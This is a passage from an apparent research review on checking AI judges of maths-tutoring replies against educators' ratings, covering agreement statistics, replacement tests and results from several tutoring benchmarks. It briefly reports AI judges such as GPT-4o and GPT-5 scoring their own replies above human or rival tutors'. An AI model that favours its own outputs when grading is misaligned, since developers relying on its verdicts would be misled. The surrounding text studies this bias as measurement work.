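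The rate at which educators agree with each other is a benchmark for the judge, often called the human ceiling. If two teachers give the same verdict on 80% of replies, a judge that matches each of them 80% of the time does about as well as another teacher would, and demanding 95% would be unreasonable.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared GPT-4o, which scored students' written answers in a science task, with human annotators. The annotators first rated about a tenth of the material. The researchers then compared the model with each annotator in turn, using the other annotators as the reference. GPT-4o did at least as well as every annotator. Agreement, on a measure similar to kappa, was 0.740 among the humans alone and 0.752 with the model included.

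As this result suggests, the "ceiling" is not a strict limit. A judge can match a group's average better than any member does, because averaging reduces the effect of each member's quirks. A low ceiling is also easy to reach. If teachers barely agree because the rubric is vague, a judge that agrees with them just as little has not shown that it can recognise good teaching.

### What calibration workshops change

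Developers can raise the ceiling by training the raters together. In a calibration workshop, raters score the same replies, discuss their differences and often revise the rubric. Zhao and colleagues held four workshops before collecting their final labels.

The case for workshops is that many disagreements are misunderstandings. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some of their teachers disagreed because they were thinking of different points in the same stretch of conversation. The researchers later clarified where a moment should start and end. Nobody learns anything about teaching from such disagreements, so it makes sense to remove them.

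Workshops can also remove real disagreements. Suppose one teacher thinks "turn both fractions into sixths" is a fair hint and another thinks it gives the problem away. After a workshop, both may rate it as a leak because the rubric now defines it as one. Their agreement shows that they have learned the rule, but the second teacher's opinion has become the standard and the first teacher's no longer appears in the data. A judge with the same rule in its prompt will then appear to agree with teachers in general.

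Zhang and colleagues deliberately left more room for disagreement. They gave their teachers half an hour of training and defined scaffolding only as "making problems more accessible for students". The teachers then described in their own words what the situation called for, what the tutor did and how well it worked. This preserved a range of professional opinion, but it lowered agreement and meant that a language model had to turn the descriptions into labels.

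A developer can get some of both benefits by running a workshop and then having teachers who did not attend rate part of the sample. If the judge agrees with the trained raters but not with these teachers, the trained raters have probably learned a standard that other teachers don't share.

### Whether to average, vote or keep the spread

Most studies combine several ratings into one before comparing them with the judge. Cho and colleagues averaged the ratings, which suits a numerical scale and reduces the effect of one unusually harsh or generous rater. But if two teachers give a reply 5 and two give it 1, the average is 3, and a judge that gives a 3 would look perfect even though no teacher chose that score.

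Zhang and colleagues took a majority vote, which works better for yes/no labels and always gives an answer that most voters supported. They left out ties and ended up with labels for 998 of their 1,536 moments. Leaving out ties is reasonable because they provide no agreed answer to test against, but it also makes the test easier, because the cases that divide teachers are probably hard for a judge too.

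The alternative is to keep the spread of ratings and have the judge predict it. If three of five teachers would give a hint and two would let the pupil struggle, the judge should assign the hint a probability of 60%, and a judge that assigns either choice nearly 100% is overconfident. This fits Zhang and colleagues' view that part of the disagreement among their teachers reflects differences in expert judgment. It also suits RLAIF, where Bai and colleagues got better results from graded labels than from all-or-nothing ones.

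Keeping the spread of ratings also has problems. It treats a careless rating as a professional opinion. Measuring the spread well takes many raters, because a 2–1 split among three teachers is compatible with almost any division among teachers at large. The tutor also has to either give the hint or withhold it, and a 60% target doesn't determine which.

If the judge will only rank tutors, an average or a vote is probably enough. If it will supply a reward, it is worth paying for extra ratings on the replies that the first few teachers disagree on, and reporting the judge's results on those replies separately. In either case, the developer should keep every individual rating, because the ratings can't be recovered from an average.

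## Measuring agreement between judge and educators

Once the developer has the judge's and the educators' ratings, they can measure how well the two sets match. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, lists nine common measures of agreement. A judge can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

In an invented example, educators read 200 tutor turns and mark 40 as leaking the answer. The judge correctly flags 24 of these and wrongly flags 16 of the other 160.

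| | Judge: leak | Judge: no leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educators: leak | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Educators: no leak | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Raw agreement is the share of turns that the judge and the educators label the same way, here (24 + 144) / 200 = 84%. A judge that never flags anything would still score 80%, because it would match the educators on all 160 turns they didn't flag.

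Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. The educators and the judge each flag 20% of the turns. If they chose those turns independently, they would both flag 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% and both clear 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so they would agree on 68%. Kappa measures how much of the remaining 32 points the judge achieves:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

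For the judge that never flags, chance agreement is 80%, the same as its raw agreement, so its kappa is 0.

Unlike either figure above, the false acceptance rate shows which kind of mistake the judge makes. It is the share of turns the educators reject that the judge approves, here 16 of 40, or 40%. If the judge's verdicts were used as a reward, training would reinforce these wrongly approved turns.

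### When leaks are rare

Now suppose only 10 of the 200 turns leak and the judge's error rates stay the same. It catches 6 of the 10 leaks and wrongly flags 19 of the 190 clean turns. Raw agreement rises to (6 + 171) / 200 = 88.5%, because there are more clean turns and the judge labels those more accurately. But chance agreement rises to about 84%, and kappa falls to 0.29.

The same effect appears in real studies. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts agreed on 92.6% of labels, but kappa was only 0.067 because nearly all the labels were "correct". One judge in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, had a kappa of 0.85 on one type of violation and slightly below zero on two rare types. Kappa can even be undefined when agreement is perfect, as in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), where both annotators gave every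 item the top score on one criterion.

Papers differ on whether to report kappa when labels are skewed. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it for that reason. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) treats a low kappa as a finding, because three models labelled nearly every answer "false" in one category but did not agree on the exceptions.

The fall in kappa for leak detection reflects a drop in the share of the judge's flags that were right, from 24 of 40 in the first sample to 6 of 25 in the second. A developer who acted on the flags in the second sample would mostly be correcting good turns. The fall does not mean that the judge has become worse at recognising leaks, so kappas from samples with different shares of leaks are a poor way to compare judges.

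A popular alternative, Gwet's AC1, uses the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement:

chance = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (K − 1)

Here K is the number of possible labels and πₖ is the average share of ratings that the two sides give to label k. In the first sample, chance agreement is 0.32 and AC1 is 0.76. With only 10 leaks, AC1 rises to 0.86. Neagu and colleagues chose AC1 to compare their two human raters because it works better when labels are unevenly distributed.

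AC1 is much less suitable for showing that a judge can find leaks. The judge that never flags also scores 0.76 in the first sample, and it scores 0.95 in the second, higher than the judge that catches some leaks. Publishing the four counts alongside the chosen statistic helps because readers can calculate all of these figures from them.

### How many turns are enough

The judge caught 24 of the 40 leaks (60%). Because the sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, from about 45% to 74%. The judge may therefore miss anywhere from about a quarter of leaks to more than half.

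Only the 40 leaks among the 200 turns can be used to estimate the catch rate. If there were only 10 leaks and the judge caught 6, the interval would be 31% to 83%. Narrowing it to about five points either side would take some 370 leaks, or 1,850 turns if one in five leaks. Finding or writing extra leaks takes less work than labelling that many ordinary turns. The true uncertainty is also somewhat larger if many turns come from the same conversations, because a tutor that leaks in a certain way may do so repeatedly.

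### Which statistic suits which ratings

For yes/no labels where one label matters more, such as "leak", the usual choices are precision, recall and F1:

precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = correct flags / all leaks

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the first sample, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.60. Recall is the catch rate, so the false acceptance rate is 1 minus recall. F1 is useful when both missed leaks and false alarms matter, but it depends on which label researchers treat as positive. It is 0.60 for "leak" and 0.90 for "no leak". A paper could report either of these as "F1", or their plain average (0.75), or their average weighted by how common each label is (0.84).

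Weighted kappa, the version used in *ExplainRoute*, suits ordered scales:

weighted κ = 1 − Σ(w × observed) / Σ(w × expected)

The sums run over every combination of the two raters' scores. "Observed" is how often a combination occurs, and "expected" is how often it would occur by chance. The weight w is either the gap between the two scores (linear) or its square (quadratic). Compared with linear weights, quadratic weights penalize small gaps less relative to large ones.

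Krippendorff's alpha is convenient when there are several educators and each rates only some of the turns:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is measured between ratings of the same turn, and expected disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. Alpha works for plain labels and for scales. In the first sample it is 0.50, the same as kappa, and like kappa it falls when leaks are rare.

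If only the order of the scores matters, a rank correlation is enough. Kendall's tau takes every pair of replies and counts how often the judge and the educators put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Spearman's rho, the other common choice, is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Neither measure reflects how harsh the judge is, so a judge can rank replies well and still disagree with educators about which ones should pass, as in *ExplainRoute*. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports a similar gap with a different correlation measure. Of 54 judges, 36 correlated strongly with human ratings, but only 27 also passed a comparison based on kappa.

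Pairwise accuracy is the share of reply pairs in which the judge prefers the same reply as the educators, so guessing scores 50%. Researchers have to decide how to count ties. Neagu and colleagues gave their judge 550 pairs of tutor replies that people had already sorted into good and poor scaffolding. The judge scored the good reply higher in 516 pairs, lower in 2 and equal in 32. They counted ties as failures and reported 93.8%. Counting each tie as half a success would raise this to 96.7%, and dropping ties would raise it to 99.6%.

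### Why the figures are not interchangeable

Lee, Park and colleagues published every combination of human and AI labels for their 300 chatbot replies, so a reader can calculate several statistics from the same data:

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.76 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.55 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.59 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.66 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.72 |

If one paper reported the 0.72 and another the 0.55, the first judge would look clearly better, even though the labels are identical.

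Readers therefore need to know which statistic a paper reports. Zhao and colleagues report an alpha of 0.93 among their annotators for answer leakage, and in the same table they report the judge's "alignment" with the annotators as 0.87. If that is also an alpha, the judge agrees with the annotators almost as well as they agree with each other. If it is raw agreement, and the judge and the annotators each flagged a fifth of the turns, it would correspond to a kappa of about 0.59.

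Pooling criteria can also inflate the agreement figure. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), agreement between human raters was higher when calculated across all criteria together than when calculated for each criterion and then averaged. If nearly every tutor is polite and few give good hints, raters will agree that politeness scores are higher than hint scores. That raises the pooled figure even if the raters disagree about which hints are good.

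### Single verdicts and tutor averages

So far, the comparisons have mostly been item-level, meaning they measure whether the judge is right about each turn. System-level agreement is whether the judge gives whole tutors the right average score or ranking. A correlation across versions of a tutor, like the one Google's LearnLM team has reported, measures system-level agreement.

Suppose the 200 turns in the first sample came from four tutors, with 50 turns each:

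| Tutor | Educators flag | Judge flags | Both flag | Turns with different labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| D | 16 | 16 | 11 | 10 |

The judge gives the correct leakage rate for every tutor and ranks all four correctly, yet it mislabels 32 turns. The rates match because, for each tutor, the judge misses as many leaks as it falsely flags. If the judge tended to miss leaks phrased as questions, and only tutor D leaked that way, the judge would underestimate tutor D's leakage rate.

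Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured both kinds of agreement on 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between replies from two anonymous chatbots. Five AI judges had kappas of only 0.05 to 0.30 with the users' votes. Rankings of the nine chatbots based on each judge's verdicts had Kendall's tau values of 0.17 to 0.89 with the users' ranking. Two judges with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30 had a tau of 0.89, so a judge can rank chatbots well despite weak item-level agreement. However, two others with kappas just above 0.20 had a tau of only 0.67.

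The voters were not expert educators, and each contest had only one vote, so some of the item-level disagreement probably reflects individual taste. The rankings also could not show whether a judge's errors favoured particular chatbots, because with only nine chatbots, random errors could have produced any of the correlations Han and Kim observed.

A developer choosing between tutors mainly needs system-level agreement. Training rewards individual replies, so it needs item-level agreement, but even a good item-level figure can mislead. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) points out that a judge can agree well with people overall but still rank responses to the same prompt poorly. For example, a judge and educators might both give high scores on easy fractions problems and low scores on hard ones. Their scores would correlate even if the judge could not tell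 a hint from a refusal. A developer can check for this by having educators rank several replies to the same pupil and comparing their rankings with the judge's.

### Could the judge replace an educator?

The human ceiling helps the developer interpret these figures if both comparisons use the same statistic on the same turns. The AI classifier that Lee, Park and colleagues used had a kappa of 0.53 on the replies held back for testing, well below the 0.90 between the two human raters.

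When leaks are rare, raw agreement makes the human ceiling too easy to reach, because a judge can exceed it without finding any leaks. Suppose two educators each flag 10 of 200 turns, with 4 flags in common. They agree on 94% of turns, which sets the human ceiling. A judge that never flags a turn agrees with each of them on 95%.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal test of whether a judge could replace a human rater. It needs at least three raters, and they suggest 50 to 100 items. For yes/no labels, it works like this:

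1. Leave out one educator.
2. For each turn, compare how many of the remaining educators agree with the judge and how many agree with the educator left out. Whichever has more support wins, and a tie counts as a win for both.
3. Calculate the judge's share of wins and the left-out educator's share.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the educator's share minus an allowance, ε.
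5. Repeat for every educator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The allowance reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers, because experts cost more. The judge therefore gets the most leeway against the best raters. If an expert won on 90% of turns and the judge on 75%, the judge would still succeed against that expert, given enough turns.

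The basic test can also pass a judge that never flags a turn. If the educators agree perfectly and 10 of 200 turns leak, each educator wins on every turn and the judge wins on 95%, well within the allowance. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a version that gives rare labels more weight. When the 10 leaks together count as much as the 190 clean turns, the judge's share drops to 50% and it fails. The judge in the main example, which misses 40% of leaks and wrongly flags 10% of clean turns, also fails the weighted test, though it would pass the unweighted one on this sample.

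*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative for studies where different people rate different items. The test repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, usually three, and replaces one with the judge's. The judge passes if the test can rule out a drop in agreement larger than a small margin, by default a tenth of the humans' own disagreement. If the educators' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the allowed drop is 0.04.

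Across 20 datasets, none of them about tutoring, 71 of 201 pairings of judge and dataset passed the test. About 100 items were often enough to run it, though yes/no labels need more. One dataset had known correct answers, so the test itself could be checked. On that dataset, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because in simulations a judge answering at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1.

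Passing either test is evidence that the judge could take one educator's place on a panel. It is weaker evidence that the judge can work alone, since the other panel members can outvote its mistakes.

### Verbal labels as pass marks

Papers often describe kappa values in words, but their labels differ. A kappa of 0.65 counts as "substantial" in *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) and "moderate" in *AdversaBench* (2026). *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* cites 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement, then notes that many texts require 0.80.

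Even if everyone used the same labels for kappa values, judges with the same kappa could make very different errors. Suppose a second judge catches only 22 of the 40 leaks in the first sample but never flags a clean turn. Its kappa is 0.66, which *AgentJudgeBench* would call substantial, compared with 0.50 for the first judge. Yet it approves 45% of the leaks, while the first judge approves 40%. A developer trying to prevent leaks would therefore do worse by choosing the judge with the better label.

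It makes more sense to set a limit on each kind of error before seeing the results. A developer might require the whole 95% interval for the false acceptance rate to be below 10%. With 40 leaks in the sample, the judge would then have to catch all of them.

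## How well judges match educators on overall tutoring quality

In 2024, two AI judges gave scores that mostly correlated negatively with human ratings. More recent papers report judges that agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Judges have improved, but by less than these results suggest, because several of the later studies used easier questions or statistics that make agreement look higher.

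### The first checks

While Google was developing LearnLM-Tutor, an early education-tuned version of its Gemini model, Jurenka and colleagues used AI judges, which they called critics, to get faster feedback than human raters could give. The critics' average scores tracked human ratings across a few versions of the tutor, but the main account gives no figure for agreement on single replies. Tracking a few averages is a weak test, because even two unrelated rankings of four versions have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly. If each version also wrote more fluently than the last, a critic that scored only fluency would have tracked the ratings just as well.

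Maurya and colleagues had two open models, Prometheus 2 and Llama-3.1-8B, score the individual replies in MRBench. Prometheus 2's developers trained it to grade other models' output. The human labels came from four people with postgraduate degrees in computer science. The researchers did not require teaching experience because they thought anyone who understood middle-school maths could judge the replies as a user would. When two of the four labelled the same dialogues, their agreement (kappa) was 0.71.

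The researchers calculated the Pearson correlation between each judge's scores and the human labels for each of the nine tutors. On guidance, Prometheus 2's correlation was negative for eight tutors and ranged from −0.72 to 0.04. On revealing the answer, it was negative for all nine.

A judge with no ability to assess teaching should have a correlation close to 0, not −0.72. A strong negative correlation means that the judge distinguished between the replies but ranked them in the wrong order. This could happen if it applied the prompt's reversed scale in the usual direction. The results across tutors fit this explanation. Phi-3, a small model, identified the student's mistake in 29% of its replies, which left plenty of variation for a judge to detect, and the correlation was −0.67. Llama-3.1-405B identified it in 94%, so there was little variation to rank, and the correlation was −0.03.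 However, the human-likeness scale was also reversed, and its correlations were slightly positive, which doesn't fit. Maurya and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it is poor evidence for or against the judges' ability to recognise good teaching.

### Fifty teams and one set of labels

A year later, *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) reported a much more thorough test of the same labelling scheme, in a competition with more than 50 teams. The organisers released 2,476 labelled replies, and the teams predicted labels for 1,547 new ones. Some teams prompted a general model and others trained a model on the labelled replies. The organisers did much of the labelling themselves, so this was again a comparison with researchers, not practising teachers.

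Four of the five tracks used MRBench criteria, each with the labels "yes", "to some extent" and "no". The main measure was macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

| Criterion | Best macro F1 | Best accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "yes" | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Mistake location | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
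| Providing guidance | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Actionability | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

The last column estimates kappa from the published accuracies, assuming that the most accurate system used each label about as often as the annotators did. This allows a rough comparison with the six organisers, whose Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) was 0.64 when they all labelled the same 83 replies. The best systems were roughly level with the organisers on judging whether the tutor had spotted the mistake, and clearly behind on guidance. Guidance may be harder for people too, but the 0.64 wouldn't show this because it covers all the criteria together.

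These results are also the best of 86 to 153 submissions per track, all scored on the same replies, so luck will have helped the winners a little.

Much of the error came from the middle label, "to some extent". Across the four tracks, every team got the same four replies wrong, and three of those had this label. When the organisers merged it with "yes", the best macro F1 on guidance rose from 0.58 to 0.79. A developer who only needs to separate some guidance from none could use the second figure, but it is not evidence that a judge can tell a good hint from a mediocre one.

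In the dialogue that the teams found hardest, a family of seven shares 42 cookies, 63 sweets and 21 brownies. The question asks how much each person gets if "each person gets the same number of each dessert". The student correctly works out 6 cookies, 9 sweets and 3 brownies, then rejects this because the three numbers differ. GPT-4's reply began "That's correct!" and praised the student. The organisers marked it as failing to identify the mistake, which was the student's misreading of the question. Most of the teams' predictions for replies to this student were wrong. A judge has to solve the problem and identify the student's misunderstanding before any knowledge of teaching helps. One of the stronger teams had its model write out the correct solution before rating the tutor.

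Accuracy also depended on which tutor wrote the reply. Averaged across teams, predictions were wrong for 18% of Phi-3's replies and 20% of GPT-4's, but for 37% of the human experts' and 42% of Llama-3.1-8B's. A judge's accuracy on one tutor's replies is therefore at best a rough guide to its accuracy on another's.

### What the 0.78 in TutorBench measures

Srinivasa and colleagues report 78% raw agreement between experts and the TutorBench judge, Claude Sonnet 4. They collected three expert ratings for each of 2,475 pass/fail criteria, using 69 experts and 250 examples. The experts agreed with each other 75% of the time, so the judge agreed with an expert slightly more often than another expert did.

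These figures are not corrected for chance, so how impressive the judge's result is depends on how many replies passed. If passes and fails were equally common, the judge's 0.78 would correspond to a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.50 between experts. If 80% of the verdicts were passes, the kappas would be 0.31 and 0.22. The judge has the higher kappa in both cases, but in the second, agreement between experts would be a very low standard to compare it with.

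A second test used the majority vote of the three experts as the right answer on the 1,900 criteria with the heaviest weights. The judge's F1 was 0.82 and the best single expert's was 0.91. But 0.91 is too high a standard for the judge, because it is the top result among 69 people, each of whom rated only some of the criteria. Each expert's own rating probably also counted towards the vote, which would have raised the experts' scores. According to Srinivasa and colleagues, the judge was closer to the majority than the median expert was.

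So the judge can probably stand in for one of these experts on a single criterion, but the criteria are narrow. For example, the judge checks whether the text of a reply explains why the student should take a square root, but the expert who wrote the criterion had already decided that a good reply needs that explanation. The paper gives no figure for agreement on a reply's total score, where one mistake on a criterion worth 5 points can outweigh several correct verdicts on minor criteria.

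### Experienced tutors and GPT-4o

Cho and colleagues asked for broader judgments. Eight student tutors, with an average of 35 months of maths tutoring experience, and GPT-4o rated 40 replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. The overall score was the average of the three ratings.

| Criterion | Rank correlation, GPT-4o with tutors | Reliability of the tutors' average, in the two sets of replies |
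|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.54 | 0.82 and 0.82 |
| Caring | 0.79 | 0.81 and 0.78 |
| Human-sounding | 0.53 | 0.64 and 0.58 |
| Overall | 0.71 | 0.81 and 0.77 |

Noise in the tutors' ratings limits how high these correlations can go. The limit is roughly the square root of the ratings' reliability, or about 0.9 for usefulness and caring and 0.8 for sounding human. Disagreement among the tutors therefore explains part of the low correlation for sounding human, but not the low correlation for usefulness, because the tutors agreed about usefulness at least as well as about caring.

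Usefulness is also the criterion most directly about teaching. Cho and colleagues defined a useful reply as one that helps students find and correct their own mistake instead of handing them the answer. The overall figure of 0.71 doesn't show that the judge agreed with educators more closely on caring than on usefulness. With only 40 replies, that difference is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.73 for usefulness and from 0.63 to 0.88 for caring.

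The study then used GPT-4o's scores to compare sources of replies. GPT-4o rated its own replies above those of expert teachers when it had guidance drawn from examples of the teachers' work. Grok, a model from another company, gave a similar result. The check against the tutors cannot show whether these ratings are accurate, because a judge that added half a point to the score of every AI-written reply could still rank a mixed set of 40 replies much as people do.

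### The same winner by different margins

Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for that kind of bias more directly in *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, a blind comparison of human and AI tutors. They showed raters 210 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair were about the same maths problem, one with a human tutor and the other with an AI tutor built on GPT-4. Five of the 35 raters compared the first five turns of each pair on conciseness, engagement, empathy and scaffolding. The raters said they had teaching experience, but the recruitment site did not verify this. GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each judged the same pairs in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if a model's verdict changed with the order.

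The judges and the raters both favoured the AI tutor on all four criteria, but on scaffolding the judges favoured it by a much wider margin. With a vote for the AI tutor scored as 1, a vote for the human tutor as −1 and a tie as 0, the raters averaged 0.11 on scaffolding, while the three judges averaged 0.69, 0.69 and 0.63. Across individual pairs, the judges' scores correlated only weakly with the raters'. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the models' assessments of tutoring are still not fully aligned with people's.

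The raters also agreed little with one another, with kappas ranging from 0.11 for conciseness to 0.25 for empathy, and 0.17 for scaffolding. With agreement this low, even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.7 with the average of five votes. Careless votes would also pull the raters' margin towards zero. The study therefore does not establish whether educators saw less difference between the tutors than the judges did or whether some of them clicked through 30 pairs without reading closely. A developer choosing between these two tutors would have made the same decision with either set of verdicts, but training on the judges' verdicts would have rewarded something that the raters mostly didn't see.

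*Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) found that human judges and GPT-5 preferred different tutors. Ten students and professors of language technology compared 105 pairs of replies from several tutors. They chose the researchers' own small tutor over GPT-5 in 54% of cases, usually because GPT-5 gave away the answer or left the student less to reason through. As judge, GPT-5 ranked its own replies higher in most cases. Its kappa with the human choices was 0.44, compared with 0.55 among the humans. A much smaller model trained to judge the replies reached 0.52.

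GPT-5 labelled each reply on four criteria rather than comparing replies directly. The researchers added up the labels to score each reply, giving 0 to any that GPT-5 judged factually wrong. A different scoring rule might have given a different kappa. The human figure is also uncertain, because only 15 of the 105 pairs went to every rater.

### Two high figures from 2026

Two recent benchmarks report the closest agreement so far. In *ELBench* (2026), which covers several kinds of educational task, the judge had an average weighted kappa of 0.83 with the human labels, compared with 0.86 among the annotators. In *L2-Bench* (2026), which covers second-language teaching, the judge had a kappa of 0.75 with the practitioners' majority vote, although the practitioners had an alpha of only 0.36 with each other.

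| Study | Human raters | What they rated | Judge | Judge with humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maurya and colleagues | 4 computer science postgraduates | 1,596 replies | Prometheus 2 | Correlation −0.72 to 0.04 (guidance) | Kappa 0.71 |
| Kochmar and colleagues | Mainly the 6 organisers | 1,547 replies | Best competing systems | Macro F1 0.58 to 0.72 | Kappa 0.64 |
| Srinivasa and colleagues | 69 experts | 2,475 criteria | Claude Sonnet 4 | Raw agreement 0.78 | Raw agreement 0.75 |
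| Pal Chowdhury and colleagues | 35 people reporting teaching experience | 210 pairs | GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 | Weak correlation | Kappa 0.11 to 0.25 |
| Cho and colleagues | 8 student tutors | 40 replies | GPT-4o | Rank correlation 0.71 | Reliability of average 0.77 to 0.81 |
| Petukhova and colleagues | 10 language technology students and professors | 105 pairs | GPT-5 | Kappa 0.44 | Kappa 0.55 |
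| *ELBench* | Annotators | A sample balanced by model and score | A Qwen model | Weighted kappa 0.83 | Weighted kappa 0.86 |
| *L2-Bench* | Practitioners | 326 criteria | One of three models tested | Kappa 0.75, against a vote | Alpha 0.36 |

Only the rows for Srinivasa and colleagues and *ELBench* use the same statistic in both of the last two columns. In the table, researchers agreed with each other far more than people with teaching backgrounds did. This may be because the researchers trained together on a scheme they knew well, or because the other raters faced vaguer questions. Agreement between human raters is highest in some of the studies that provide the least evidence about teachers.

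### What was only measured differently

The judge in *L2-Bench* agreed with the practitioners' majority vote twice as well as practitioners agreed with each other, but the paper warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority vote is less noisy than any one person's verdicts. A simple model gives a rough estimate of the effect. If half of the criteria deserve a pass, and practitioners independently give the right verdict 80% of the time, any two of them would have a kappa of 0.36, about the level in *L2-Bench*. An equally accurate practitioner would have a kappa of about 0.48 with the majority vote of three others. On these assumptions, the use of a majority vote accounts for roughly a third of the gap, and the judge was still more consistent than a typical practitioner.

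*ELBench* used a sample balanced across the range of scores, which tends to raise kappa, whereas the bunching of scores near the top lowered it in *ExplainRoute*. *ELBench* also selected its judge for agreement with human labels, so its kappa somewhat overstates the agreement to expect on new replies.

*DeepTutor* (2026), which describes a personalised tutoring system, reports a correlation of 0.82 between its judge and human raters. Across 45 tutoring sessions, the researchers calculated how often the raters and the judge each preferred DeepTutor to another system on each of ten criteria, then correlated the two sets of ten rates. The correlation shows that the raters and the judge tended to favour DeepTutor more on the same criteria, but it could be this high even if they disagreed about most individual sessions.

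Two AI judges can share the same blind spots, so agreement between them is no substitute for checking their scores against teachers' scores. *MMTutorBench* (2025), a maths tutoring benchmark that includes images, had two judges score four tutors, and their scores had a correlation above 0.98. The benchmark's main method had a correlation of 0.73 with human experts.

### What has improved

To show that judges have improved, a study would have to give an old and a new judge the same replies and compare both with the same human labels. None of the studies above does this cleanly. The closest comparison is between Maurya and colleagues' experiment and the 2025 competition, which used the same labelling scheme and conversations from the same two sources. Scores went from negative correlations to an approximate kappa of 0.5 to 0.7. The reversed scale may explain the worst early results, but few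 of the early correlations would have been strong even with the sign flipped. Part of the gain came from labelled examples, which the first judges didn't have. But the team that won on mistake identification prompted a model without training it, so better models and prompts must account for some of the gain.

*CSTutorBench* (2026), which covers tutors for block-based programming, supports the same conclusion. Its researchers first tried small language models as judges and found them far too lenient. Claude Sonnet 4 came closer to the human scores, and the researchers then revised its instructions and rubric through four versions. Although Cho and colleagues' study is also from 2026, it relied mainly on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so its figures may understate what current models can do.

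Item-specific criteria also help, and the evidence for them is cleaner. In *MMTutorBench*, a standard AI judge's scores correlated with expert scores at 0.56, rising to 0.73 when the judge had a rubric written for each problem. Such a rubric gives the judge someone else's account of the solution and of what the student needs, which the teams lacked in the dessert problem. This makes the judge more useful, but part of the skill belongs to the person who wrote the rubric, and the 0.73 correlation won't hold for questions that have no rubric.

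An agreement figure for one criterion may not hold for another. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compared models' judgments with people's on 20 datasets, most of them unrelated to teaching, and found that agreement varied widely with the quality being judged and with the raters' expertise. In tutoring, judges have fairly consistently been worse at deciding whether a tutor's help was good than at noticing that the tutor was kind or had spotted the mistake. The competing teams did worst on guidance, and GPT-4o's ratings matched the tutors' less closely on usefulness than on caring.

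## How well judges match teachers on hints and withheld answers

The evidence for AI judges is strongest on easy judgments, such as telling a hint from a worked answer, which takes little more than reading the tutor's reply. Deciding whether the pupil needed the hint is much harder, and the evidence on judgments like this is thin. They require an understanding of the pupil, and experienced teachers often disagree about them.

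### Telling a good reply from a poor one

Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, trained a reward model, which gives each tutor reply a single score, like the preference model in *Constitutional AI*. They started from a small language model and showed it about 8,100 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair marked as better. In its simplest form, training reduces this quantity:

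loss = −log σ(score of better reply − score of poorer reply)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is large when the model scores the poorer reply higher, and close to zero when it scores the better reply much higher.

The test set contained 482 replies by novice tutors, each paired with an expert teacher's rewrite. The reward model scored the expert's version higher in 84% of pairs. This figure may be slightly high, because the researchers tried several mixes of training data and kept the one that did best on these same pairs. The difference between the two replies was also usually obvious. Novices tended to correct a mistake by giving the answer, as in "The volume is 70 cubic units", while experts gave hints or asked about the step that had gone wrong.

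Even so, the prompted judges that Macina and colleagues tried, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, got less than 70% of the pairs right. Two reward models trained on preferences about ordinary chat did only slightly better than guessing. Developers therefore can't assume that a reward model that does well on chat will give good teaching higher scores.

The published scores for one maths problem suggest what the trained reward model had learned. Margaret is making 2 sandwiches for each of 24 people, using mini croissants that cost $8 for 12. A student correctly works out that she needs 48 sandwiches, then assumes that each one takes two croissants and gets $64 instead of $32. The scores for some of the replies were:

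| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Praises the wrong solution | −5.09 |
| Gives most of the correct calculation | −1.91 |
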